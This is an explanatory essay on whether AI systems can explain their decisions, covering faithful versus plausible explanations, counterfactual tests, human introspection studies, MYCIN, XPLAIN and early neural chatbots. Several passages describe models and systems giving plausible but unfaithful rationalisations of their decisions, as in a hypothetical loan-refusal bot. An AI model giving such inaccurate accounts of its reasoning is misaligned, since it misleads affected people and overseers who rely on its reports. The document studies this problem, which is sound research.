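# Whether AI systems can explain their decisions in conversation

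## What it means for an AI system to explain a decision

An AI system explains a decision when it gives a person an account of why it produced one output rather than another. Rule-based programs of the 1970s could do this by printing the rules behind their conclusions. The most capable systems of 2016 could neither give reasons for their decisions nor hold a conversation, but the chatbots of 2026 do both on request. Determining whether those reasons accurately describe the computation behind the decision is a separate and harder problem.

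In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. The system rejects an application from a woman who earns £28,000 a year and owes £9,000. When she asks why, it replies that her income is too low for the amount she wants. She asks whether more income would have changed the decision, gets a paragraph about ratios and thresholds, and replies that she doesn't understand.

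To answer "why?" truthfully, an AI system needs access to something that corresponds to the actual reason for the refusal, either within itself or in a record it keeps, and must be able to use it in a reply. It also needs to put that reason into words, which a program that only stores "refusal code 17" can't do. Fluent wording isn't enough either, since a stock letter may have no connection with the case. If the applicant says "I don't understand", the system must then work out which part of the reply she didn't follow and explain it another way. Much recent research treats explanation as a conversation of this sort. A letter can't answer questions even when it states the true reason clearly, and a chatbot that can answer them may still be rephrasing a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

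### Why a neural network leaves no list of reasons

In a rule-based program, the reason for a refusal is a line that somebody wrote, such as "refuse if debts exceed a quarter of income", and the program can print that line. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which contain no such lines.

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic carried out by many small units arranged in layers. The application goes in as numbers for income, debts and years at the same address. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit doubles the debts and subtracts half the income, both in thousands of pounds. For this applicant, that gives 2 × 9 − 0.5 × 28 = 4. Units in the next layer combine the 4 with the results of other units, and so on until the last layer produces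 a single score. If the score falls below a threshold, the bank refuses the application. Intermediate numbers like the 4 are called activations. They differ from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same.

An automatic process called training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on old loans whose outcomes the bank knows, and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as using large amounts of computation to help models learn complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. Training does not require a unit to match a consideration that a loan officer would recognise, and it does not label the units that do.

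A reader can still follow one unit with two inputs. The 4 means something like "heavy debts for this income". At an income of £45,000, the sum would be 18 − 22.5 = −4.5, and the unit would pass on zero. Whether the refusal would then become an acceptance depends on all the other units, and there may be a great many. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes internal states with millions of variables, so intricately connected that conveying them to a layperson is extremely hard. The bank could give the applicant a complete record of every weight and activation, and she would understand the decision no better, because each input entered many sums and each sum affected the score a little. Someone, or another program, has to produce a short list of reasons afterwards by choosing what to leave out.

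A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Further training turns it into a chatbot. The bank could use a chatbot in two ways. It could keep its scoring network and have a language model discuss the scores with customers. The language model would then have only the information about the scoring network that the bank gave it. Or the bank could paste the application into the language model and ask for a verdict and the reasons together.

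An account that a model writes of its own answer is called a self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such accounts are less direct than they seem, because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how the answer came about. This argument may be too quick, since the model's activations do affect its explanation, but they also affect everything else it writes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model also uses its activations to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and nobody takes that judgement for a report about the activations. Only experiments can show whether a self-explanation contains any information about how the model made its decision.

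### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier research had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Suppose a bank's neural network learned from old loans that people who applied in the early hours repaid less often, and it rejected a woman's application because she sent it at 1:10 a.m. The explanation "your income is too low for this loan" would be plausible, because she and most people she told would accept it, but it would be unfaithful because her income wasn't the reason for the rejection. "You applied at 1:10 a.m." would be faithful, though she would probably mistake it for a website error. A faithful explanation can describe an unfair or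 foolish decision, and here it is the one that would give her grounds to complain.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it, and takes this for the model's reasoning. They thought a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. They also identified a design prone to this problem, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations people have written. Such a generator gets better at imitating how explanations sound, but nothing in its training ties the text to the computation it is supposed to explain.

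A plausible account of a decision, made up without regard to what caused it, is usually called a rationalisation. (Herrewijnen and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any justification a model writes for its decisions.) Giving a rationalisation does not require an intention to deceive, and the account can be true by luck. If a bank's chatbot gives low income as the reason for every refusal, it will be right about the applicants who were refused for that reason, so a few correct explanations are weak evidence that its explanations reflect the actual causes.

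Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it describes how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so their judgments measure only plausibility. Showing that people perform well when given the explanations does not establish it either. For example, a system could highlight the words on which its answer supposedly rests, but choose random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

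What would count as a proper test is less clear, because nobody can lay a network's "reasoning process" on the table next to the explanation and compare the two. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests leaned on three assumptions:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way;
- a model decides similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar;
- the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently of one another.

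Herrewijnen and colleagues think none of these holds for language models, whose answers vary from run to run and can flip when someone deletes a comma.

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful at all. An explanation approximates the computation and so loses information, which means it will be wrong on some input and a critic will find the counterexample. The explanation "You applied at night" leaves out everything else that went into the score, but it may be faithful enough for a woman deciding whether to apply again at noon.

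### Changing the input to test an explanation

The bank can answer "Would more income have changed the decision?" without knowing the reasons for the decision, which it would need in order to answer "Why?" Someone can enter a higher income, run the system again and see whether the decision changes. The altered application is a counterfactual, a version of the input with something changed.

Wachter and colleagues proposed that people should routinely get counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank tells a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. The general form is: the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if they had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all others constant, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Such an explanation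 describes how the output depends on facts outside the system, but not how the system computes it. For an applicant who wants to contest the decision, or to get a different one next year, this can be more useful than an account of the system's internals.

In the invented case, counterfactuals would quickly expose the false explanation. The network still refuses when the bank raises the income to £45,000, but accepts when the bank moves the time of application to noon. Suppose, though, that the network would also have accepted an income of £70,000 at ten past one in the morning. Then a large enough rise in income would also have changed the decision, and "was it my income?" has no single answer. Wachter and colleagues recognised that several counterfactuals could be more helpful than just the one requiring the smallest change, and that the choice among them should take account of what the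 applicant can change.

Researchers can also test explanations at scale by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers with or without its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer studies one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Hase and Bansal measured the counterfactual kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by asking people to predict a model's outputs for edited inputs. They knew of no earlier measurement of this kind for machine learning models.

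A common way to score explanations is to measure how much they improve an observer's predictions of the model's decisions. If an observer predicts 70 of 100 altered loan applications correctly without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations score ten points. The explanation that cited low income would lose points, because an observer who believed it would wrongly expect an acceptance at £45,000. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

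Simulatability, though, measures how useful an explanation is to an observer, who may also be able to predict the model's decisions without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines the now common practice of using language models as observers because people are slow and expensive. The model under study had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would match it on 50 per cent. Observers that received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no examples or explanations, matched it on more than 70 per cent in several datasets. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. The observers seem to have done the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the model. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels like "Class_1", the highest-scoring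 explanation only revealed the hidden name.

### How well people explain their own choices

One might ask of a machine only that it explain itself as well as a person does. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt that this is a high standard. In one of their studies, which they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was of the best quality, and then said why. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Not one of them mentioned position. When the interviewer asked outright whether it could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The two psychologists had stumbled on the effect. They had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments.)

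Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by drawing on ready-made theories about what would cause such a choice, not by inspecting the process that produced it. The quality of a pair of stockings is a plausible cause of preferring it, while its position is not. On this view, a report is correct only when the theory happens to fit the case. These explanations are rationalisations in the sense above, and the people who gave them had no evident motive to mislead.

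Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up an objection to the stocking study that Smith and Miller made in 1978. Shoppers examine the pairs one at a time from left to right. If they prefer each new pair unless it is worse than the one before, they will end up choosing the rightmost pair, because the pairs are identical. Position then affects only the order of comparison. The shoppers choose by comparing quality, so "quality" is a correct answer. Insisting that position swayed them would be like claiming that the day of the week swayed a woman who viewed flats from Monday to Thursday and took the last one. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask whether their subjects had compared the pairs in this way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the study concerns the causes of a decision, whereas a test of introspection should concern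 the deciding itself.

The objection is good, but it supports the shopper's explanation less than it seems to. A shopper who believed that the last pair of stockings was better was mistaken about the stockings, whatever rule led her to that belief. An interviewer would have learned more about her choice by rearranging the pairs than by listening to her answer.

More recent evidence suggests that people can report some of their reasons accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose between homes to rent and then report how much weight they had given to each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat, whereas decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Participants were worse at reporting how they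 had combined the features. In the two studies, 35 and 36 per cent identified their method fully correctly, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Other people, who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, described the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers were probably doing more than inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. However, the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, an instruction people don't normally get when shopping.

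People are therefore an imperfect standard for machines. They can accurately report what influenced their decisions, but they can also be confidently wrong when a likelier-sounding cause is available. If the bank's chatbot gives the reason a loan officer would have given, that makes its explanation more plausible, but the explanation may still not be faithful. The methods of these studies apply to machines better than the human standard does. Researchers can change the suspected cause and see whether the decision and the stated reason change too, or they can compare the system's explanation with the guess of an outsider who has seen the same inputs and outputs.

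## Expert systems that answered why and how, 1970 to 1995

The first programs that could explain themselves in conversation worked by looking up what they had done. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. It took typed commands in English and moved coloured blocks on a simulated table. To put one block on another, it might first have to take a pyramid off the top, and it recorded each step under the goal it served. When someone asked "why did you do that?", SHRDLU looked up the step and gave its goal, such as clearing the top of the block. Each further "why?" got the next goal up, until SHRDLU answered that the person had asked for it.

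*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) counted Winograd's work among the attempts to produce explanations directly from a program instead of from text that a programmer had stored in advance. SHRDLU's answers were faithful because it reported the goals that had controlled its moves, but it only had to explain the stacking of toy blocks. Expert systems, which use a specialist's knowledge to give advice, applied the method to decisions that people had reason to question.

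### How MYCIN turned its rules into English

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its best-known feature, the WHY command, began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind whatever question the program was asking. The rule appeared in the programming language Lisp, and at their weekly meetings the researchers realised that doctors could use the display if it were in English. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and extended it.

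A MYCIN rule joins conditions to a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory test) and round, the rule concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. A certainty factor is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so each additional rule closed part of the remaining gap to 1. In one consultation, a doctor put the certainty that the organism was *E. coli* at 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

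Inside the program, the conclusion of Rule 009 reads `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. CONCLUDE is one of the 60 building blocks from which the programmers made every rule, and they gave each block an English template with blanks. To print the rule, MYCIN filled the blanks with its English phrases for the organism, the attribute and the value. A new rule made from the standard blocks therefore needed no new text. The explanation also still matched the rule after an edit, since changing the 800 to 600 changed the printed sentence as well.

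The rules alone show only what MYCIN could do, so the program kept a record called the history tree to explain what it had done for a particular patient. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, for example, it tried the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If it had not yet established whether a rule's condition held, establishing that became a new goal, and it tried further rules or prompted the doctor for the answer. Each node of the tree recorded a goal, how MYCIN had pursued it, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. When testing a rule created a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal below the node containing the rule.

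MYCIN could also answer "why not?" because the tree included failures. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus for one organism, it found the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus and reported that the rule had failed because it required the organism to be round. When asked why it had not concluded that the organism was round, it replied that the shape was definitely a rod. These answers do not show that MYCIN would have identified a round organism as streptococcus, because the rule's other conditions might have failed too.

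### An exchange about a hospital infection

The published demonstration of WHY and HOW starts at the fifteenth question of a consultation, which is whether the patient's illness with "ORGANISM-1" is a hospital-acquired infection. The doctor types WHY. Because that word could mean several things, MYCIN first restates the question as why it is important to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. It then prints its goal, finding the organism's category, and Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what has already been established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part gives the condition still to be settled and what follows from it. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes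 *E. coli*, and weak evidence, 0.1, for a different bacterium.

When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level of the tree and explains that it is using Rule 003 to identify the organism, which requires knowing the organism's category. The rule's condition that the sample come from a normally sterile source is already met, because the sample is blood. If the organism also shares certain properties with known members of its category, the rule assigns 0.9 evidence to each of those members as the organism's identity.

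Every line of these answers has a number, so the doctor can question a single line. The doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The program now moves down the tree and reports that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). If the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered, 11.

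The explanations matched the decision because both came from the same rules and the same record. But Scott and colleagues note that the explanation routines did not read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that chose which rules to try and when. Programmers had written each routine to answer one type of question, relying on their own understanding of the interpreter. If someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the program would describe a procedure it no longer followed.

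Doctors could also type some questions in ordinary English. MYCIN used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to replace each word with a standard synonym, then compared the result with about 50 patterns. A doctor could ask, "Did you consider that ORGANISM-1 might be a bacteroides?" but had to name the organism every time. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* concedes that MYCIN "had no sense of dialogue", meaning it could not use anything from an earlier exchange to interpret a question. The group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a consultation program.

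### Correct explanations that did not justify the advice

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, then tried to use them to teach medical students. He expected his tutoring program, GUIDON, to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports his surprise at how little the facility could help a student.

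His clearest example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule and show that it applied to a patient aged six, but it could not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had entered that reason, because MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it. Without the reason, however, a doctor reading the trace has no basis for judging when to break the rule. If the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, for example, dark teeth are the lesser harm. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still fail to show why the advice is good.

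Some clauses in the rules were there to control the program's questions rather than to give medical reasons. One rule takes alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria and also requires the patient to be over 17. The age clause stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks, but it is printed among the other conditions and looks like a clinical finding. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so a rule's number often explained why one question came before another. The WHY command gave the medical goal of a question but not the reason for its timing. A student who watched the program to learn how to approach a patient would have picked up an order of questions that came from data entry.

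Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support is the reason a rule holds, structure is how findings and diseases are grouped, and strategy is the plan for what to consider and when. Rule 543, for instance, links corticosteroid drugs to unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Its support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Clancey also wrote a small program that explained 40 meningitis rules by placing each finding in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For an alcoholic patient, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can reach the lungs and that the patient's defences are low.

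Adding such reasons raises the problem of where to stop. The tetracycline explanation could go on to describe how the drug binds chemically to bone. Clancey answered that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as patients' dislike of black teeth. The right depth then depends on the listener, and a printed rule contains no information about the listener.

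The builders also could not rely on the experts to supply the missing reasons. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave a justification so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using it. Medical students had long learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. The explanation is plausible, like the shoppers' reasons for preferring one pair of identical stockings, but biologists have discredited it.

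### XPLAIN kept the reasons used to build a program

William Swartout met the same difficulty in an MIT program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous slightly above the useful dose. In 1979 he had medical students and doctors run the program and ask him questions about it. They wanted to know how it calculated things, why its actions were sensible, and what its questions meant. One user could not tell whether abnormal but unchanging kidney function counted as "stable".

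The program could answer only questions about its methods. When it asked for the level of calcium in the blood and the user typed "why?", it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. It didn't give the medical reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker, and the two together can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat. Swartout compared the program to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder.

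A trace could also include too much. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program's explanation included adding the condition to one list and removing it from another. This was faithful to what the program had done, but the steps were only record-keeping, and Swartout judged them more likely to confuse a physician than to help.

His remedy was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. The resulting system, XPLAIN (Swartout, 1983), started from a domain model and a set of domain principles. The model held facts, such as the effect of high calcium on the heart, and the principles were methods, such as checking whether a patient may be unusually sensitive to a drug before setting the dose. An automatic programmer took an abstract goal, used the principles to break it into smaller goals, and used the facts to make those goals specific, until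 it reached instructions a computer could run. It recorded the goal, principle and fact behind each instruction. To justify asking about calcium, XPLAIN could find the current instruction in that record and trace it back to the danger it was meant to prevent.

MYCIN's history tree showed which rules the program had used, while XPLAIN's record showed why the program contained its instructions. A programmer's comment can do that too, but programmers don't have to update comments when the code changes. XPLAIN's justification was the actual derivation of the code, although it could be no better than the facts and principles people had supplied. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way, but he did not address users' questions about what terms meant.

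### Planning an explanation so that the listener can question it

Programs that gave better reasons were still no better at conversation. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, complained that expert systems could not clarify an explanation that a user had misunderstood, or answer a follow-up question in context. Moore had recorded human advisers doing this. In one session, which Moore and Paris (1992) reproduced in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, a student responded to a teacher's explanation with little more than "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher offered another way of solving the problem. The teacher plainly had no complete picture of what the student knew, but he could wait for a reaction and try again.

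From such studies, and from their experience of building systems, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew up nine requirements:

- Fidelity: an explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The system must generate the text from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, not from templates or passages that a programmer wrote beforehand.
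- Knowledge from multiple sources: the system can draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a history of what it did.
- Naturalness: explanations follow the patterns of human discourse, and those in one dialogue form a coherent set.
- Responsiveness: the system answers follow-up questions and offers an alternative when an explanation does not satisfy the user.
- Flexibility: it has several strategies for answering the same question.
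- Sensitivity: explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the dialogue so far.
- Extensibility: developers can easily add new types of question and new strategies.
- Portability: the general strategies work in any subject, and developers can add special ones for their own.
- Adaptive capabilities: the system changes its strategies and learns new ones from experience with users.

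Fidelity is what later researchers call faithfulness. The ban on templates is stricter than fidelity requires. MYCIN filled its templates from the rule in use, so they would have misled only if someone changed what a building block did. Most of the other requirements concern the listener, and a system could meet them while giving false reasons. Moore and Paris offered no way to measure any of the nine requirements.

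They put many of these ideas into the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which they developed with Swartout and others at the University of Southern California. Like XPLAIN, it derived an expert system from general principles and kept a design history. One system built with it, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested improvements to Lisp programs. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris works through a dialogue in which a user wants to make a program easier to maintain. The advisor recommends replacing `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)`. Both set *x* to 1, and the user asks why the advisor recommends the change.

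The design history contains six goals that this replacement serves, ranging from the specific (apply this replacement) to the general (improve the program). The system keeps a user model, a list of what it assumes the user knows and wants. Two of the six goals, improving the program and making it easier to maintain, are on that list. The system chooses the second, which is more specific, to avoid explaining what the user already understands. It answers that it is applying changes that make programs easier to maintain, and that this replacement is one of them.

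The user asks "Why?" a second time. MYCIN would have moved up the goal tree and explained why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain, which the user had asked it to do. Most people would take the question to be about the last thing they heard, and so to mean why SETF makes a program easier to maintain. The advisor interprets it the same way because it has stored a plan of its previous explanation, which records the purpose of each sentence and which came last. It answers that a change improves maintainability if the new instruction has a more general use than the old one. SETF meets this test because it can give a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ can give one only to a simple variable.

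When the user asks what a generalized variable is, the system defines it as a storage location that any accessor function can name. The user types "Huh?", which doesn't indicate what went wrong. But the stored plan records that the goal of the last explanation was to convey a concept and that the method was a definition. The system keeps the goal but gives examples instead, namely the two halves of a Lisp pair, which the functions CAR and CDR name.

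Moore and Paris describe how the planner chose among its strategies. It started with a goal for the user, such as knowing a concept, and found every strategy in its library that could achieve it. It scored each strategy on its assumptions about the user, its use of familiar concepts, its links to earlier remarks, its specificity and its length. It then multiplied each score by a weight the designers had set by hand and added the results. With a weight of −0.9 on assumptions, the strategy that relied on the most assumptions about the user lost 0.9 points, and one that relied on half as many lost 0.45. The planner recorded its choice, the alternatives it had not tried and the assumptions it had made. If the user failed to understand, those assumptions were a likely cause.

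The system had one record of why it gave its advice and another of how it had explained that advice. Asking "Huh?" changed the wording and the examples, but the explanation stayed tied to the design history. Paris claims that such explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate", but this guarantees only that the text matches the knowledge base. She acknowledges that some readers will not agree that SETF makes a program easier to maintain. They can at least see from the explanation which claim they dispute.

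### Why the approach did not carry over to learned networks

People had to write down every reason that these systems gave. Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules so that a new program, NEOMYCIN, could represent its strategy explicitly. This took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules, who had to untangle what each clause was for. The systems that Paris lists for the Explainable Expert Systems project were "demonstration-size": the Lisp advisor, a prototype for finding faults in computer networks, and another to assist cardiologists in intensive care. Detailed models of each user would have added to the work, and Moore and Paris called writing them by hand "prohibitively time-consuming". Follow-up questions were attractive partly because the system could use a poor model and let the user correct it.

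The conversations were also narrower than the printed examples suggest. Users of the Lisp advisor had to ask questions in a restricted form of English. In one version they could point to part of an explanation and choose a question from a menu. "Huh?" worked because the system had planned the preceding text itself, from a small number of possibilities, about objects its designers had defined. Moore and Paris left open how the system should handle interruptions and whether it should ever discard its record of earlier explanations.

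More knowledge and better grammar might have eased those limits, but they would not have helped with a neural network. MYCIN could fill a template because its rule contained a named attribute and a named value, and WHY could climb the history tree because each node was a goal a doctor would recognise. A network has only unlabelled activations in place of these attributes, values and goals. The equivalent of XPLAIN's design record would be a log of every change training made to the network's weights. That log would be complete and accurate, but Moore and Paris's planner could not have used it, because it would contain no goal, principle or fact to put into a sentence.

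## Why AI systems could not explain themselves in conversation in 2016

By 2016 neural networks had overtaken hand-written rules in recognising speech and images and in playing the board game Go, but unlike the rule-based programs, they could not answer "why?". Some other programs could chat, though badly, and they played no part in the decisions people wanted to ask about. Writers and researchers of the time gave two explanations, that machines lacked language and that a trained network had no reasons that could be put into words.

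### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to control territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone where it seemed certain to lose territory. Will Knight recounts in *AI's Language Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) that two television commentators wondered whether they had misread the move or the machine had malfunctioned. The stone became the foundation of a strong position in the centre, and AlphaGo won the game.

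Nobody could ask AlphaGo what it was doing, and its makers did not know. Knight later heard David Silver, who designed AlphaGo, tell a conference in New York that the move had surprised his team as much as everyone else. During the game, they could see only AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which hardly changed after the move. Knight reports that it took several days and careful analysis to find out more. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, and its practice games had shown that the move gave an unusually strong position.

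*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose its moves by combining two kinds of network with a search. A policy network suggests moves worth considering, and a value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. The search looks ahead through sequences of moves and replies, and it needs both networks because there are too many sequences to try them all. If each player had 200 possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, positions. Keeping only the five most promising moves at each turn leaves 5⁴, or 625, which the value network can score without playing the game to its end.

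### A chatbot that learned from film dialogue

In an article published on 9 August 2016, Knight wrote that AI still hadn't mastered language. Siri and IBM's question-answering system Watson could follow simple commands and answer basic questions, but they couldn't hold a conversation. Knight visited Quoc Le, a Google researcher who wanted people to be able to ask machines what they were thinking about. Le had built a program that learned to converse from the dialogue of 18,900 films. When asked about the purpose of life, it answered, "To serve the greater good." When asked how many legs a cat has, it answered, "Four, I think," and for a centipede it answered, "Eight."

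Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, explain how such a program works. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a set of internal numbers, using the new word and the numbers it had before. When it reaches a marker for the end of the question, those numbers hold whatever it has kept of the sentence. (Researchers called them a "thought vector", a generous name.) The network then writes its reply one word at a time, as later language models do. It gives every word in its vocabulary, 100,000 of them in the film version, a probability of coming next. In the simplest version, it always prints the likeliest word and stops when that is the end marker. The probability of a whole reply *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ … to a question *q* is the product of the steps:

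P(reply | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *q*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

The researchers trained the network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, adjusting its weights to make the real next line more probable. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the researchers treated each sentence as a reply to the one before, even though the same character may have spoken both. On lines held back from training, the network reached a perplexity of 17, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. A simpler model that predicted each word from the previous four had a perplexity of 28.

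Suppose that after the centipede question the network gave "eight" a probability of 0.12 and "four" a probability of 0.10. It would print "eight". A true answer to "why eight?" would be that 0.12 is more than 0.10, followed by some account of how millions of lines of film dialogue had produced the two numbers. The network could not give that answer. It treated "why?" like any other line and predicted what a film character would probably say next.

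In one published conversation, a researcher pressed the network for a definition of morality and asked why living had anything to do with it. The network replied, "you're not a cop". In another, it gave its job as lawyer, then as doctor when the researcher asked what it did. It had no job, so if the researcher had asked why it chose the law, any answer would have described somebody else's life. Even "I think" may not have reflected uncertainty. When asked how many legs animals have, the network added the phrase to its correct answer for cats and its wrong answer for spiders (three), but not to its wrong answer for centipedes. These few replies can't rule out a faint link with the network's uncertainty, but training rewarded the phrase wherever a character was likely to use it.

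Unlike MYCIN, the film network kept no record of its reasons and had no access to another system's. If Google had connected it to AlphaGo's screen to answer questions about the game, it would have given the same answer to "why did you play there?" wherever AlphaGo had put the stone.

Vinyals and Le also trained a version on chats from a computer helpdesk. It helped one user fix a failed connection. When another user's browser kept crashing, it wrote that the issue was with "the system performance, nasser, tools". The user asked what that was, and it replied with a question about whether the machine ran Windows, though the user had already said it ran Linux. The browser seemed to work by the end of the session and the user thanked the network, so it could be useful even when it could not clarify what it had written.

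The researchers had four people compare the film version's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot that the researchers describe as rule-based. At least three of the four judges preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. They called 20 a tie and disagreed on the rest. This was a fair test of which program gave the better-looking reply, which for "why" questions means the more plausible one. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that people talk to exchange information, usually over many turns, and that predicting the next line doesn't capture that aim.

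### How long a machine could keep a conversation going

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build a "socialbot" that could chat for 20 minutes about subjects like sport, politics and films. Owners of Amazon's voice assistant could ask it to chat, and it connected them to one of 15 competing programs without telling them which. They could stop at any time, and then rated the program from one to five.

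By the end of the semi-finals in August 2017, the median conversation lasted one minute and 35 seconds, according to Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*. The three finalists had a median of one minute and 53 seconds and 11 turns over the whole competition. These times reflect users' patience as well as the systems' ability, since many people must have tried the novelty once and left. The longest tenth of conversations lasted more than five minutes and 43 seconds. In the final, selected people held the conversations and three judges scored them. The winner averaged ten minutes and 22 seconds, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020). Progress was slow at first, and *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports a median of two minutes and eight seconds for the following year's semi-finals.

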